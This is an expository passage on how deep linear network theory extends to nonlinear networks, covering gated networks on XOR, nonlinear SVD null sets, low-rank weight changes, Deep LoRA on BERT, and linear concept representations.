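Much of the linear theory still applies to a nonlinear network if each input keeps the same pattern of active units throughout training. Gated deep linear networks meet this condition because fixed gates open or close their linear pathways for each example. According to Jarvis and colleagues, each pathway learns from covariance matrices computed only from the examples that pass through it. The scalar equations apply if these matrices share singular directions and the weights align with those directions.

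Every ReLU network has an equivalent gated network, because its pattern of active units can be copied into the gates. Such a copy doesn't explain anything, so Jarvis and colleagues look for the smallest set of gating patterns that reproduces the ReLU network's learning. They illustrate this with the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which a pair of ±1 inputs belongs to one class if the two are equal and to the other if they differ. No linear classifier can solve this problem. They then add a third input, equal to Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, which lets a linear classifier succeed for any positive Δ.

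One candidate has two pathways, one for each class, and the other has four, one for each example. When the weights start small, the pathway with the stronger input-output covariance learns sooner. In the first candidate, each pathway receives half the examples and its covariance has strength Δ/2. In the second, each receives a quarter and the strength is √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two strengths are equal at Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82.

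ReLU networks with 128 hidden units followed the loss curve of whichever candidate was faster. When Δ was below about 0.82, they therefore learned a nonlinear boundary, even though a linear one would have separated the classes. A theory without gates could not have predicted this switch.

In a larger task, the network receives an object and one of three contexts, and outputs the object's properties. The matching gated network has one pathway that is always open and three that are each open in two contexts. The ReLU network therefore reuses units across contexts instead of forming a separate module for each. Jarvis and colleagues attribute this reuse to faster learning. In these examples they treat the gates as given and constant. For tasks whose structure is less clear, they suggest finding the gates by clustering the ReLU network's activity.

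### Null sets that depend on the input

Another approach replaces the null space with a null set for each input. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) defines this set as all the inputs that produce the same output as the given input. For a linear map, this is the null space shifted to pass through that input. For a ReLU layer whose weight matrix is the 2-by-2 identity, the null set of (1, 1) is a point, that of (1, −1) a half-line, and that of (−1, −1) a quadrant.

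The definition belongs to a nonlinear version of the singular value decomposition,

f(x) = U Σ v(x),

where U and Σ play their usual roles and v is a nonlinear map that preserves lengths and never sends two inputs to the same point. The row set of an input contains all the inputs for which the part of v(x) that Σ discards stays the same. Brown and colleagues prove that most common architectures have such a decomposition on a bounded set of inputs, once one subtracts a reference output. This includes transformers with a fixed maximum length.

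The decomposition is not unique. For any number c greater than the largest ratio of output length to input length, one can set every strength to c, let U be the identity, and put the unused length of each input into the discarded part of v. The strengths and row sets therefore depend on how the analyst constructs v, while the null sets depend only on the network.

One can also compute null sets for the first layer, the first two layers and so on. These sets never shrink as layers are added, like the null spaces of the partial products in a linear network. But the dimensions of the null sets can vary between inputs, so no single barcode describes the whole network.

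### Low rank in trained weights

Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 paper, which proved the alignment theorem for separable data, also included an early test on a practical network. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier with ReLUs, convolutions and max-pooling, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They measured how close the network's three final dense layers were to rank one with their ratio, which equals 1 for a rank-one matrix. The layers are 1024 by 4096, 4096 by 4096 and 4096 by 10, so the lowest possible ratios are 0.031, 0.016 and 0.32. The measured ratios were much higher, both with the default starting weights in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and with Gaussian starting weights that gave each dense layer the same norm.

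Ji and Telgarsky describe this as a reduced form of alignment, but the ratio doesn't measure the angles between layers. Random Gaussian matrices of these shapes already have ratios of about 0.047, 0.031 and 0.33. The theorem also concerns networks with one output, and this network had ten. A last layer that treated all ten classes alike would have nine equal strengths and a ratio of 0.33, about the same as a random matrix of that shape.

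Later experiments examined how the weights had changed since the start of training, which is closer to what the invariant-subspace theorem describes. Balzano and colleagues show this change for the next-to-last layer of four networks: a deep linear network and a fully connected nonlinear one trained on MNIST, and a convolutional network (VGG) and a vision transformer (ViT-B) trained on CIFAR-10. In all four, only a small share of the singular values grew. Balzano and colleagues also cite evidence that later layers tend to have lower rank than earlier ones. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each, which by itself favours low rank near the output.

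*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* reports that changes to the first layer are also low-rank in fully connected networks with four layers and smooth activation functions. It tests whether the remaining directions matter, and finds that networks restricted to low-rank matrices matched the accuracy of full ones on several classification tasks if they started in the right subspaces.

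*Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the gradient of ReLU networks at the start of training. In a three-layer network of width 1,000 with a target of rank 5, five singular values of the middle layer's gradient were clearly larger than the rest. The mask of active units sets some entries of the gradient to zero, like the missing entries in matrix completion. This adds noise but preserves the strongest directions. The subspace could still drift later, when the pattern of active units changes.

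### Linear products inside BERT

Some of the linear theory applies directly to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method for fine-tuning language models that freezes each pretrained weight matrix and adds a trainable product BA of two thin matrices. The loss depends on B and A only through this product, so the conservation law holds exactly for B and A under gradient flow, however nonlinear the rest of the model is.

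LoRA usually starts one factor, B, at zero and the other at random values, so the factors are unbalanced. In an experiment that Balzano and colleagues describe, the norm of one factor hardly changed while the other changed quickly. Dominé and colleagues' results on linear networks with unequal layers suggest the same pattern. LoRA+, which gives B a higher learning rate, converged faster in the same experiment.

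Yaras and colleagues replaced BA with a product of three full-width matrices. They added one product to each of 72 attention and feedforward matrices in BERT, a pretrained language model. They then trained the products with Adam on STS-B, a task of rating how similar two sentences are. All the trained products had very low rank. The subspace spanned by each product's eight strongest input directions stayed close to its final position during training, and the loss continued to fall after the subspace had settled.

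They then compressed the three-matrix product as they had for matrix completion. The resulting method, Deep LoRA, has only 192 more parameters per adapted matrix than ordinary LoRA when both use rank 8. With 1,024 training examples per task and ten trials, Deep LoRA scored higher than ordinary LoRA on each of eight tasks from the GLUE language benchmark. The average gain was 0.028, ranging from 0.004 on MRPC, a paraphrase task, to 0.090 on CoLA, a grammar task. CoLA accounts for 40% of the total gain across the eight tasks. On STS-B, Deep LoRA also scored higher with 16, 64 and 256 examples, and the gain was largest with 16.

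After training on 256 examples, every matrix that ordinary LoRA added had the maximum rank of 8, while most of those from Deep LoRA had ranks between 0 and 4. Deep LoRA left most of BERT's matrices unchanged. These ranks include very weak directions, since the cutoff can be as low as 10^(−8), so a rank of 8 does not mean that eight directions affected the output.

These experiments support the prediction that deeper products favour lower rank, even with Adam and a nonlinear loss. They do not test the prediction on BERT's own weights, which stayed frozen.

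### What nonlinear hidden layers represent

Braun and colleagues tested whether the difference between task-specific and arbitrary hidden representations also appears in ReLU networks. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST from small starting weights, and the similarities between the hidden vectors reflected the digit classes. They then optimised the hidden vectors of 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants, while keeping every training image's predicted class the same.

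For a stricter test, they started from eight trained networks and changed the weights in four ways that leave the outputs on the training data unchanged:

- rescaling the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden units
- adding units with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones
- duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights
- changing the first layer's response to input directions that never occur in the training data.

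With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. Noise in the inputs hurt only the networks that responded to unseen input directions. Noise in the weights hurt the other three kinds more than it hurt the original networks, although networks with duplicated units lost less accuracy because the noise in those units partly averaged out. These results match those for linear networks. Braun and colleagues constructed the weights by hand, so the simulations do not show which of these solutions gradient descent would reach.

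### Linear concepts in nonlinear networks

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study when a network represents a concept with the same hidden direction in different contexts. Their main example uses red and blue squares and circles. For each colour, they subtract the average hidden vector of the circles from that of the squares, then take the cosine between the two differences. If the cosine is high, a linear classifier trained to recognise shape on red objects is likely to work on blue ones too.

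The cosine is lower when part of the hidden vector depends on the combination of shape and colour. Let ν_x be the squared size of this part in the inputs, relative to the part that depends on shape alone, and let ν_y be the same ratio in the targets. For a linear network with h hidden layers, Yang and colleagues derive the final cosine in the last hidden layer:

(1 − q) / (1 + q), where q = ν_x^(1/(h+1)) × ν_y^(h/(h+1)).

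If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, the cosine is 0.33 with one hidden layer, 0.48 with three and 0.55 with eight. So the targets have more influence in deeper networks, and the inputs have less. The derivation assumes layers of equal strength, suitably symmetric data, and an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden vectors.

*Deep linear networks* tested the theory on small residual networks, which are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. The networks were trained from 20 random seeds on rendered images of objects, with 1,000 images per class. As the linear theory predicts, smaller starting weights led to a higher peak in the cosine during training, and deeper networks ended with a higher cosine. In an eight-layer network, the cosine also rose from layer to layer.

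Another prediction can fail depending on the activation function. If the targets have no part that depends on the combination, so that ν_y is zero, the final cosine in a linear network is 1 for any inputs. Yang and colleagues show that for infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and balanced, centred data, the cosine is 1 only when ν_x is at most 1. By their formula, the cosine before the ReLU falls to zero at ν_x ≈ 3.5 and to −0.33 at ν_x ≈ 6.5. Networks with an S-shaped activation function stay much closer to the linear prediction.

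They also prove that, in the same wide networks, neither activation function can increase the size of the cosine. They therefore tested two trained transformers, replacing GELU with the identity in the block just before the measured layer. In DINOv3, a vision model, this raised or preserved the cosine for shape in every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, they tested 18 bilingual concepts, such as the difference between English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. The cosine rose for all 18, and linear classifiers worked at least as well on new contexts for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. These measurements concern hidden vectors, so they provide little evidence about the subspaces of the weights.

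### How to test a prediction

A trained network can have low-rank weights for reasons unrelated to depth. A single linear layer that starts at zero also ends with rank 2 on the running task. A last layer with ten outputs can't exceed rank 10, and LoRA fixes the maximum rank in advance. A useful test therefore has to measure something these explanations don't predict.

1. Choose a specific prediction before training. With ten outputs, for example, the invariant-subspace theorem suggests that at most 20 singular values of the change in a hidden layer's weights will grow. The starting weights and the first gradient also predict which directions they will occupy.
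2. At several points during training, compute the singular value decomposition of the change in the weights. Measure the principal angles between its strongest directions and the predicted ones.
3. Repeat the measurement with controls. An untrained network shows what the architecture and random start produce on their own. Shuffling the entries of the weight change keeps their sizes but destroys their directions. Training on shuffled labels keeps the inputs and the optimiser the same, and the predicted subspace should move to fit the new labels.
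4. Vary the depth and the starting scale separately, with several random seeds. Smaller starting weights should make the stages of learning more distinct, and extra layers should widen the gaps between strong and weak directions. Compare networks at the same training loss, because deeper ones that start small take longer to learn.
5. Set the small singular values of the weight change to zero and measure how much the outputs change on new data. For comparison, remove a random part of the same size, and then the strongest directions.

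The last step is necessary because weak directions can determine the output. Suppose W_1 has rows (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the output is five times the difference between the two hidden units. When both units are active, the output is exactly x_2. W_1 has strengths of 1.41 and 0.14, and x_2 enters only through the weaker direction, which accounts for 1% of the squared weights. Removing that direction reduces the output to zero. This could not happen in a balanced linear network, because W_2 would have the same two strengths as W_1 and could not amplify the weaker direction so much.

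### Whether linear models are the right place to start

Nam and colleagues argue for studying linear models first because the layered structure seems to explain many phenomena, including sudden gains in ability, low-rank features in classifiers and the difference between lazy and rich training.

Deep linear networks cannot solve the XOR problem. If the inputs x_1 and x_2 are ±1 and the label is y = x_1 x_2, the average of y x is zero, so the best linear map is zero and extra linear layers cannot improve on it. A ReLU network can solve the problem with four hidden units, each active on one of the four inputs. Jarvis and colleagues object more generally that real tasks need nonlinear functions, which deep linear networks cannot compute.

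Nam and colleagues point out that a model can be linear across its layers without being linear in the raw inputs. The inputs to their model are ready-made parity functions, which generalise XOR to more inputs. Each function is a skill to learn, and some skills occur in the data more often than others. Once calibrated on the most frequent skill, the model closely predicted when a ReLU network with one hidden layer would learn the others, as training time, data or the number of parameters grew. The ReLU network had to construct the parity functions itself, however, so the model explains the order in which the network learns the skills but not how it constructs the functions.

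Their explanation of neural collapse has a similar gap. At the end of training, an image classifier's last hidden vectors often cluster tightly around their class average. The standard model of this process treats the hidden vectors as free parameters, multiplies them by the last weight matrix, and trains both, which makes it a two-layer linear network. It assumes that the earlier, nonlinear layers can produce whatever hidden vectors this training finds.

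The other main objection concerns the assumptions behind the exact results. Simon and colleagues include deep linear networks among the solvable cases that support a future theory of deep learning, and suggest that any complete theory would have to cover them. They also acknowledge that the usual analysis relies on simplified data and carefully chosen starting weights, and they consider finding solvable models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights an important next step. Some such models exist, including networks with one hidden layer and quadratic activation functions. Others have targets that depend on only a few input directions, and researchers have proved that nonlinear networks can learn these targets from fewer examples than methods with fixed features. Each of these models covers only part of nonlinear learning, and no common framework yet connects them.
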